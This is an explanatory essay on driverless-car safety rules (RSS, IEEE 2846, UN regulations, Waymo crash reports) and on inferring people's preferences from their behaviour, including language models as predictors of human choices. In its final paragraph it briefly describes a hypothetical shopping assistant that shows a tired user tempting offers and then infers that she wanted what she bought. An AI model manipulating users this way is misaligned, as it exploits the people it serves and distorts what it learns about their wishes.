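With no limit, the rear car must treat the car ahead as if it were already stopped, and the lane carries about half as many cars as in the first row. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that traffic could not flow normally under this assumption.

The lower limits also carry a risk of collision. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that keeps a 22-metre gap and uses all the leeway in the rules will hit it at about 28 km/h. Under RSS, the front car would be responsible because it braked harder than the limit, even if it braked to avoid hitting a child.

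As long as the front car brakes no harder than the limit of 8 m/s², the rear car can't hit it. When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has ρ seconds before it must brake, and the minimum includes the distance it travels in that time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this with a computer-checked proof for movement along the lane. The proof covers the mathematical model, so it can't establish whether 8 m/s² is the right limit for real drivers.

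### Pedestrians in view and out of view

RSS sets different limits on the pedestrian behaviour a car must expect, depending on the road. On a residential street, a stationary pedestrian has priority, and the car must be able to stop before it comes within half a metre of her, the distance she would cover if she accelerated at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slowed down at the same rate. On a faster road with a pavement, the car may assume that she won't suddenly run out. But if she steps into the road while the car still has room to stop, it must brake, even if it has a green light.

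This last rule doesn't depend on knowing where a pedestrian is going, so it could have applied to Elaine Herzberg in Tempe as long as Uber's software kept track of her movement.

Hidden pedestrians are harder to deal with because a car could hardly move if it had to assume that someone might run out from behind any parked vehicle at any speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore limit the speeds that a car must expect from people and vehicles it can't see, and let it assume that a hidden pedestrian will not jump into its path. Once the pedestrian appears, the ordinary rules apply, and if the car responds properly but still hits her, it isn't responsible under those rules.

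The assumed speed makes a great difference to how fast the car may drive. Suppose a child could emerge 2 metres to the side of the car's path, and the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². To be sure of stopping before the child reaches its path, wherever along the road she emerges, the car must keep to these speeds:

| Fastest the child is assumed to move | Time to reach the car's path | Highest safe speed for the car |
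|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s (slow walk) | 2 s | 32 km/h |
| 2 m/s (jog) | 1 s | 11 km/h |
| 3 m/s (run) | 0.67 s | 4 km/h |

Requiring cars to expect running children would slow them to walking pace beside every row of parked vehicles, but a limit set at a child's walking speed would not have covered the girl in Santa Monica, who crossed quickly. RSS allows the limits to vary with location and conditions, so a regulator could require cars to expect running children only outside a school at drop-off time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't suggest values for such limits.

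### A standard list of assumptions

The IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, took up the same idea without adopting any one company's model. Its *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the problem using the example of a driver passing a pedestrian. The driver could allow for the pedestrian leaping sideways into the road at any moment, or rely on experience of what pedestrians usually do.

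The resulting standard, IEEE 2846-2022, is based on experience. For a set of common traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other people's "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that engineers must consider when building a safety model. In RSS, for example, b_max is an assumption about the car ahead. Engineers can use a model other than RSS, as long as it accounts for the listed behaviour.

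IEEE's working group excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard's scope, and warns that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car designed around sensible assumptions about pedestrians could therefore still mistake one for a bicycle.

Engineers also need numerical values for the assumptions. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, offers guidance on choosing these values for a given situation, updating them as the situation develops, and checking them by examining how the safety model behaves with them. The document is a "recommended practice" (IEEE, 2024) and leaves developers a good deal of freedom, which matters because a developer whose cars keep shorter gaps can offer faster trips.

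### The careful and competent driver

Regulators also decide what a car must handle by asking what a good human driver could handle. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, applies this to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Such a system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and the regulation uses a "competent and careful" human driver as the standard for what is preventable.

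When another car cuts in, this modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of about 0.77 g within a further 0.6 seconds. If the modelled driver would have avoided the collision, the automated system must avoid it too. At 60 km/h, the highest speed the regulation originally allowed, the modelled driver travels about 19 metres before starting to brake.

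Regulation 157 avoids some of the hardest cases by allowing the system to operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A robotaxi in a city has to share the road with pedestrians and cyclists, often with no barrier against oncoming traffic.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard to self-driving vehicles in general. Before a vehicle can operate, the government must decide whether it can drive itself safely and legally. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the principles behind this decision aim to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes Britain's roads safer overall.

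In June 2026, the UK government asked the public to comment on a draft of these principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft covers five themes: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Anticipation is an important addition because the driver in Regulation 157 only reacts, as the attentive driver in Waymo's Santa Monica comparison apparently does. Under the British principles, a regulator could also ask whether a careful driver would have slowed down beforehand.

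People agree less about what "careful and competent" means. *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, a study by Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues for Britain's transport department, reports that earlier consultation had found no clear understanding or definition of the phrase. In one UK government consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% did not. None of the opponents thought it was too strict, and people on both sides asked what it would mean in practice.

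The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a British charity, warned in its response to the government that overall comparisons between automated vehicles and human drivers can hide important differences. For example, an automated car might do better than a careful driver on motorways but worse around children.

### The UN's 2026 rules and the American approach

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle rules adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two versions because countries approve vehicles differently. The Global Technical Regulation, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The parallel UN Regulation No. 185 suits countries where an authority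 approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in Europe.

Under the new rules, a manufacturer must have a system for managing safety and must test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. It must also present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle can handle all of the driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. After vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring them and report problems.

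This approach is more flexible than a fixed formula and can cover city streets as well as motorways. But an approval authority must judge each manufacturer's argument about which behaviour its cars should expect, and two authorities could reach different conclusions. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but cautioned that they are a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

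The United States relies mainly on finding problems after cars are on the road. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report crashes above certain thresholds if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Since June 2025, companies have had to report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly. The order sets no standard for how a car should drive, though NHTSA can use the reports to open investigations and seek recalls. In May 2026, NHTSA began renewing its authority to collect the reports for another three years.

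California approved regulations in April 2026 that let police cite the company that owns a driverless car for the car's traffic violations, according to *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026). Traffic law limits what the automated car may do, but it does not specify how much law-breaking the car should expect from other road users.

### An SUV on the wrong side of the road

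A crash in Los Angeles in September 2026 shows how hard that second question is. The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving robots, reproduces the account Waymo filed with NHTSA. It identifies the filing as report 30270-16670, but a source label on the same page has a different number.

At 10:07 pm, a Waymo car was driving southeast in the right-hand lane. An SUV coming the other way at high speed entered an intersection and crossed three lanes towards the Waymo car. The Waymo car began to slow, but the SUV kept coming against the direction of traffic and hit it head-on, pushing it backwards into a streetlight. The SUV's driver was taken to hospital with what Waymo called "alleged serious injuries". NHTSA publishes these accounts as companies submit them, and early versions may be incomplete.

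Under RSS, when two vehicles face each other in one lane, both must brake, and the one going the wrong way must brake harder. On Waymo's account, the SUV's driver didn't, so that driver would be responsible. Waymo's car would also have had a duty to swerve if it could without causing another crash, but the account doesn't mention whether it had room.

Braking alone probably couldn't have prevented the collision. Waymo's account gives no speeds, but suppose its car was travelling at 12 metres per second and the SUV at 25 when the SUV turned towards it from 50 metres away. Even if the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², they would have collided 1.6 seconds later. The car would have almost stopped by then, reducing the closing speed from 37 to 26 metres per second.

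A stricter rule could not feasibly have required the car to prepare for such a driver. For two cars approaching each other in adjacent lanes, each travelling at 15 metres per second, the RSS formula for head-on traffic requires 69 metres between them. This assumes a response time of half a second, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the car in the correct lane and 6 m/s² for the other. If every oncoming driver might cross the line, a car would have to keep that distance from all of them, which is impossible on a two-way street. Stopping wouldn't make it safe either, since the formula assumes that the driver on the wrong side will brake.

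So a workable rule has to let cars assume that oncoming drivers will usually stay on their own side. But drivers cross over often enough that a large fleet will encounter it. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) republishes two other federal reports of this. In one, a car drove the wrong way up an off-ramp towards a Waymo in Daly City in March. In the other, an SUV crossed a double yellow line into a slowing Waymo in Los Angeles in May. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) gives Waymo's account of a July crash in Los Angeles, in which a car struck a pedestrian, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo.

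A car could start with narrow limits on the behaviour it expects and relax them for a driver who has already broken a rule, as the robots in the walking experiments widened their forecasts after unexpected behaviour. The SUV in Los Angeles was speeding before it crossed the intersection, which was a possible warning. But many drivers speed and then stay in their lane, so a car that reacted strongly to each of them would brake needlessly many times for every crash it made less severe.

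RSS makes a more abrupt change of this kind. When another driver fails to respond properly and a collision is imminent, the car plans its escape assuming that the driver will keep the same acceleration. This assumption is a very simple forecast, so the rules reduce the need for prediction in ordinary traffic, but the car still depends on it when someone behaves recklessly.

### Who should choose the limits?

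Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the parameter values, because these determine what every driver may assume about every other. They argue that automated cars and human drivers could have different values, since software responds faster, and that wet or icy roads would need their own. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Even with measurements of how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², someone must still decide how much slower traffic should be to protect people from those who do.

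Public numbers at least make this choice visible, so an outsider can dispute a limit of 8 m/s². A learned predictor also contains assumptions about how often people brake hard or run into the road, but these are much harder to dispute because they are spread over millions of parameters and can change when a company retrains the predictor.

Published numbers can still be wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example of a pedestrian running at 10 km/h and calculate that cars should stay about 15 metres from her path ahead. Their stated response time and acceleration give only about 5 metres. The error doesn't affect their main argument, but a similar one in a regulation could make every car keep three times the intended distance, or a third of it.

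### Is blame the right measure?

A car can be blameless in a crash that puts someone in hospital. Under a standard based on responsibility, the Los Angeles crash doesn't count against Waymo's car, and similar crashes wouldn't either, however many there were. A company that tried only to avoid blame would also have little reason to reduce the force of collisions that other people cause.

Some crashes have no responsible party under RSS. For example, a car may be following another at a proper distance when the leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car may not have room to stop, but it isn't responsible for the crash, because RSS allowed it to assume that the leading car would keep a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The leading car broke a rule but wasn't in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this result, because planning for a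 stopped vehicle in front of every leading car would require a gap of at least 45 metres at motorway speed.

They reply more broadly that nobody can promise to avoid every crash. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them all from hitting it, and it can be sure of avoiding that position only by not driving. They also argue that crash statistics accumulate too slowly. By their estimate, a fleet would need to drive 30 million miles to show that it causes no more fatal crashes than human drivers, and 30 billion miles to show that it is a thousand times safer. Any change to the software would mean starting again.

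Their case against statistics is weaker than it was in 2017. Waymo's fleet has driven about nine times the first distance without a human driver, with injury rates far below those of human drivers. But that is still less than 1% of the second distance, and Waymo has updated its software many times during those miles. A company can test a new version against a set of rules before release, but can measure its effect on crash rates only afterwards.

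Crash rates can also expose harm that a blame rule misses. A driver who runs into the back of another car is usually presumed to be at fault, even if that car braked for no good reason. NHTSA nevertheless concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes by braking unexpectedly. Counting every crash makes such a pattern easier to notice, if investigators know how far the cars have driven. IIHS notes that American companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can calculate a rate only for companies that choose to publish their mileage, as Waymo does.

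## Reward learning and language models: the same assumptions outside driving

Safety rules and crash rates both concern what people do. A self-driving car doesn't need to know why the cyclist ahead is in a hurry, as long as it can predict where she will be in three seconds. An AI assistant that books travel or invests savings for someone needs to know what that person wants, and their behaviour may be a poor guide because people make mistakes.

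Engineers often use the same method to predict drivers and to work out what an AI assistant's user wants. They assume that the person is noisily rational and infer a reward from her actions, as in the merging experiments. In driving, a wrong reward can still produce good forecasts. But an assistant may pursue the inferred reward, and then any error in the reward becomes an error in its goal.

### The same lunch, opposite wishes

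In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how irrationally she pursues it. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, the procedure that turns the reward into actions, and an observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

Suppose a woman orders cake instead of fruit at lunch every day. The table gives three explanations, and the last column shows what an assistant should order for her under each one.

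| How she chooses | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What she orders | What the assistant should order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake | Cake |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | 0 | 1 | Cake | Fruit |
| Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cake | Either |

All three predict her lunch perfectly. The habit in the last row also fits any other reward, even one under which she much prefers fruit. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which reward is hers, because the observer in the proof already knows what she would do in every situation. Perfect predictions of what road users do wouldn't, on their own, identify their rewards either.

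The noisily rational formula has the same ambiguity. She picks cake 88% of the time if θ = 2 and the rewards are 1 for cake and 0 for fruit, but also if θ = −2 and the rewards are swapped. Engineers usually avoid this by requiring θ to be zero or more, which assumes that people don't work against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because no observation of behaviour can establish it.

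When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs, so the first two rows are about equally simple. A realistic account of a person, which lists her tastes and biases separately, is probably longer than a list of what she does. The result is only semi-formal because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

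Nobody would seriously believe that a woman always orders the lunch she likes less, but our reason is what we already think about people rather than anything she did. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and they suggest building these shared judgements into the software.

The ambiguity matters most when both explanations are believable. In the yellow-light survey, people who stopped despite a 5% chance of red may have exaggerated the risk of a ticket, or may have been worried about a crash as well as a ticket. A car can treat them alike because they all stop, but an adviser should correct the odds for those who exaggerated them and respect the fear of those who were worried about a crash.

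### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Researchers usually study this problem with simulated people because nobody can observe a real person's reward directly. Chan and colleagues point out that even asking people what they want requires an assumption about how their answers relate to their wishes. Their simulations showed that treating a biased person as merely noisy leads to worse inferences about what she wants. They also showed that if the observer knows the bias, such a person can reveal more about her wishes than a perfectly rational one.

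Suppose a large prize lies at the end of a long detour and a small prize is nearby. A rational person always goes for the large prize, so her path doesn't show whether she cares about the small one. A short-sighted person heads for the small prize if she values it at all.

Chan and colleagues tested this in 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. They gave the observer the correct model of each person's bias and up to 30 steps of behaviour. For every type of bias except a distorted view of gains and losses, the observer learned more from a biased person than from a rational one at one or more strengths of the bias.

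They found the same pattern in a simulated motorway merge with four possible rewards. The table shows their scores converted into the typical probability that the observer gave to the driver's true reward. Guessing among the four rewards would give 25%.

| How far ahead the driver plans | Log loss | Typical probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
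| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |

The observer learned almost nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead, because that driver, unlike the short-sighted ones, took the same path even when speed mattered more.

This advantage depends on the observer having the right model. A short-sighted person may walk to the small prize because the large one is too far ahead to enter her plans. An observer who assumes she is noisily rational will take this as evidence that she values the small prize almost as much as the large one. In the simulations, assuming a slightly different form of short-sightedness harmed the observer's inferences much less.

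### How accurate the human model has to be

No model of a person will be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a small error in the model can, in the worst case, make the inferred reward almost completely wrong. For any recording of someone choosing among continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one.

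The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recording. Suppose the recording shows her turning the wheel to 0.4137. People with one particular reward might be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a value in a window a trillionth wide around that number. This moves only about 0.1% of the total probability, but it makes the recording overwhelming evidence for that reward, which an observer relying on the model would miss. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, and it is hard to imagine a real person with this quirk.

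They also proved a more encouraging result:

average of ‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here w stands for the weights in the person's true reward and ŵ for the inferred weights. D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between what she does and what the model predicts, in the situations she meets. The constant c is larger when her actions distinguish more sharply between rewards. If a better model cuts D to a quarter, it halves the upper bound on the typical distance between the true and inferred rewards.

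The result requires behaviour to change smoothly with the reward. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it must not become more attractive again as the reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can break this rule.

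They also derived limits on D for particular biases, but these can be too loose to be useful. Suppose a person has five possible actions and rewards of at most 1. She values a reward one step away at 90% of an immediate one, but the model assumes 99%. The formula then guarantees only that D is below 900. In the yellow-light experiment, the noisily rational model had a divergence of about 0.04, which was considered a poor fit.

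The experiments are therefore more informative than the guarantee. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect play could mistake where they were trying to land. The researchers trained software to imitate the players, then moved the observer's model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The error in the inferred landing spot shrank as the model improved, with no sign of the sudden failures in the worst-case proof.

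This supports work on better human models, but the test was easier than an assistant's task. The reward was a single number, the position of the pad, and the experimenters could check the answer because they had chosen that position themselves. An assistant has to infer wishes that nobody has written down.

This doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues' simulations, because treating a bias as random noise can be a large error in the human model.

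### Estimating how much planning a person does

One way to improve on treating mistakes as random noise is to estimate how much thought someone put into a choice. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of a person in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. She goes to the orange star when it is easy to find and settles for the blue one when the route to the orange star is hard to work out. The noisily rational model can't explain this difference if the route to the orange star is equally long in both cases, because its formula depends only on how good an option is and ignores how hard it is to find.

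Their method gives each person a planning budget β, such as the number of steps she looks ahead. The observer doesn't know the budget, so the model adds up the predictions for every possible value:

P(a) = Σ P(β) × P(a | R, β)

P(a | R, β) is the chance that someone with reward R and budget β takes action a. A computer then finds the reward and the distribution of budgets that make the recorded actions most probable. Many planning methods improve their answer step by step, so a single run can cover all the budgets, which is faster than trying each one separately. For example, a search 20 steps deep also produces the answers for one step, two steps and so on along the way.

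Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people in a maze with five exits. It predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for the noisily rational model, and recovered their budgets almost perfectly. However, the simulated people planned exactly as the method assumed.

The gain was much smaller on real chess games. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the method predicted 44.17% of moves. A rival method, which estimates how far players rely on habit rather than calculation, predicted 43.77%, and plain imitation of past moves predicted 42.06%. The inferred budgets still made sense, since they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move.

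The researchers also tried a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out. Accuracy again barely changed, and when they grouped the rounds by difficulty, the new method was slightly less accurate than the noisy one (82.7% against 83.5%). The new method's main benefit with real people so far is a more meaningful description of how they think. An assistant could use that description to give a hint to someone who hasn't looked far enough ahead, instead of concluding that she doesn't want the better option.

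Chess also avoids the hardest part of the problem, because the researchers could safely assume that both players wanted to win.

### Language models as predictors of people

A language model can predict people's choices without an explicit reward or planner, much as Waymo's predictors forecast traffic. Its training text includes a lot about human behaviour, but people's written accounts of their decisions differ from how they make them.

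Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models from 2024 to predict 9,831 choices that people had already made between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option that paid more on average, while people's real choices correlated with that option at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with people's choices. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

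In a second test, the models had to infer a person's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, who also tend to assume that others act rationally. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can therefore seem to understand people while predicting them badly, because people make the same mistakes.

Overestimating people can also make a player lose a game. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), language models played a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100. In a common version, the winner is whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. If the guesses average 36, the winning number is 24, but a player who expects everyone to reason perfectly picks 0. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost by playing "too smart". People adapt to such opponents,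 as pedestrians may adapt to driverless cars. Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites an experiment in which people picked lower numbers against language models than against other people.

Most tests of newer models measure what a model chooses for itself, not what it predicts others will choose. A model could maximise its own payoff and still predict that people won't maximise theirs. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with maximising the average payoff, compared with 0.14 for people. No leading model's choices correlated above 0.42 with people's. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, similar to ones on which people are known to depart from the best choice, so the gap in everyday decisions may be smaller.

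More recent models vary in how they treat risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compared five models in 13 realistic scenarios. Most chose almost entirely by average payoff, but Claude Opus 5 strongly avoided risk in six of them. Either approach could be wrong for a particular user.

A model can also make human-looking choices for different reasons than people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) ran 140,000 trials in which 12 models chose between a standard and a premium product. Every model picked the premium product more often when the prompt described a treat rather than a routine purchase, as people do. According to the theory they tested, a treat makes people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes. This matters for prediction because two buyers who make the same choice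 at today's price can choose differently when the price changes. But the study compared the models with a theory of human choice, not with people facing the same questions.

Models are also not always more rational than people. Teo reviewed 15 comparisons in strategic games and reported that models were often fairer or more cooperative than people. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational ones in tasks about beliefs.

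Direct tests of prediction are less common, and their results are mixed. *SimBench* (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human behaviour and found that even the best had limited ability to simulate groups of people, although larger models did better. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that every model tested failed to reproduce participants' initial opinions. When the models weren't given those opinions, they also changed their simulated opinions differently from people. Neither study focused on whether models overestimate rationality, so it is unclear how much of the error Liu and colleagues found remains in the strongest models of late 2026.

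There is good evidence on the other side. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Memorization can't fully explain this, because many of the studies appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. But these were average effects across large groups, and errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects were the right size, since it would still be 0.85 if every one were doubled.

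Training language models on records of human choices helps them predict people, as it did for driving models. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions matched people's answers in unseen studies 36% better than its base model's did. Another model, Centaur, was trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people and predicted human choices better than specialised psychological models did.

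Much smaller models can now do about as well as Centaur on some tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested several on experiments they hadn't trained on. In one test of loss aversion, a model with 14 billion parameters had a log loss of 0.50, compared with 0.51 for Centaur, which has 70 billion. People's choices were still hard to predict, since a loss of 0.50 means that the model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

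Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur models behaviour without explaining the thinking behind it. That would hardly matter for a car, but it matters a great deal for an assistant, because even a model that predicted every choice correctly would not show whether the woman in the lunch example wants the cake.

### What driving has that other fields lack

A self-driving car's forecast proves right or wrong within seconds. If the car predicts that a driver will stop and she doesn't, the recording shows the error, and engineers can train on it that week. Someone who follows an assistant's advice about a pension may not know for 30 years whether it was good, and will never see what would have happened otherwise.

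Driving data are also plentiful and repetitive. In Waymo's recordings, thousands of drivers faced nearly the same junction, but a person chooses a career or a mortgage only a few times, under circumstances that few others share. Survey choices between gambles are easier to collect, but they may be weak evidence of how people make such decisions, just as responses to imagined yellow lights may be weak evidence of how people respond to real ones.

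The largest difference from driving is that harm is harder to measure. Nearly everyone agrees that a collision is bad, and an investigator can work out how fast the car was going. If an assistant moves someone's savings into safer investments, and she ends up with less money but fewer worries, whether that harmed her depends on what she wanted, which the assistant had to infer. An engineer would therefore need to know what she wanted before using the outcome to check the inference.

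Unlike a car, an assistant usually has time to ask what a person wants, and it can often choose a step that the person can undo. The answer is one more piece of behaviour, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. But most people can say whether they want something simple, such as cake, and it is reasonable to assume that they usually mean it.

Asking works less well if the assistant influences the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss systems that steer people into situations where they choose badly by their own standards. A shopping assistant could show someone tempting offers when she is tired, record what she buys and infer that she wanted it. The assistant would get better at predicting her purchases, but its records would not show that she regretted them.
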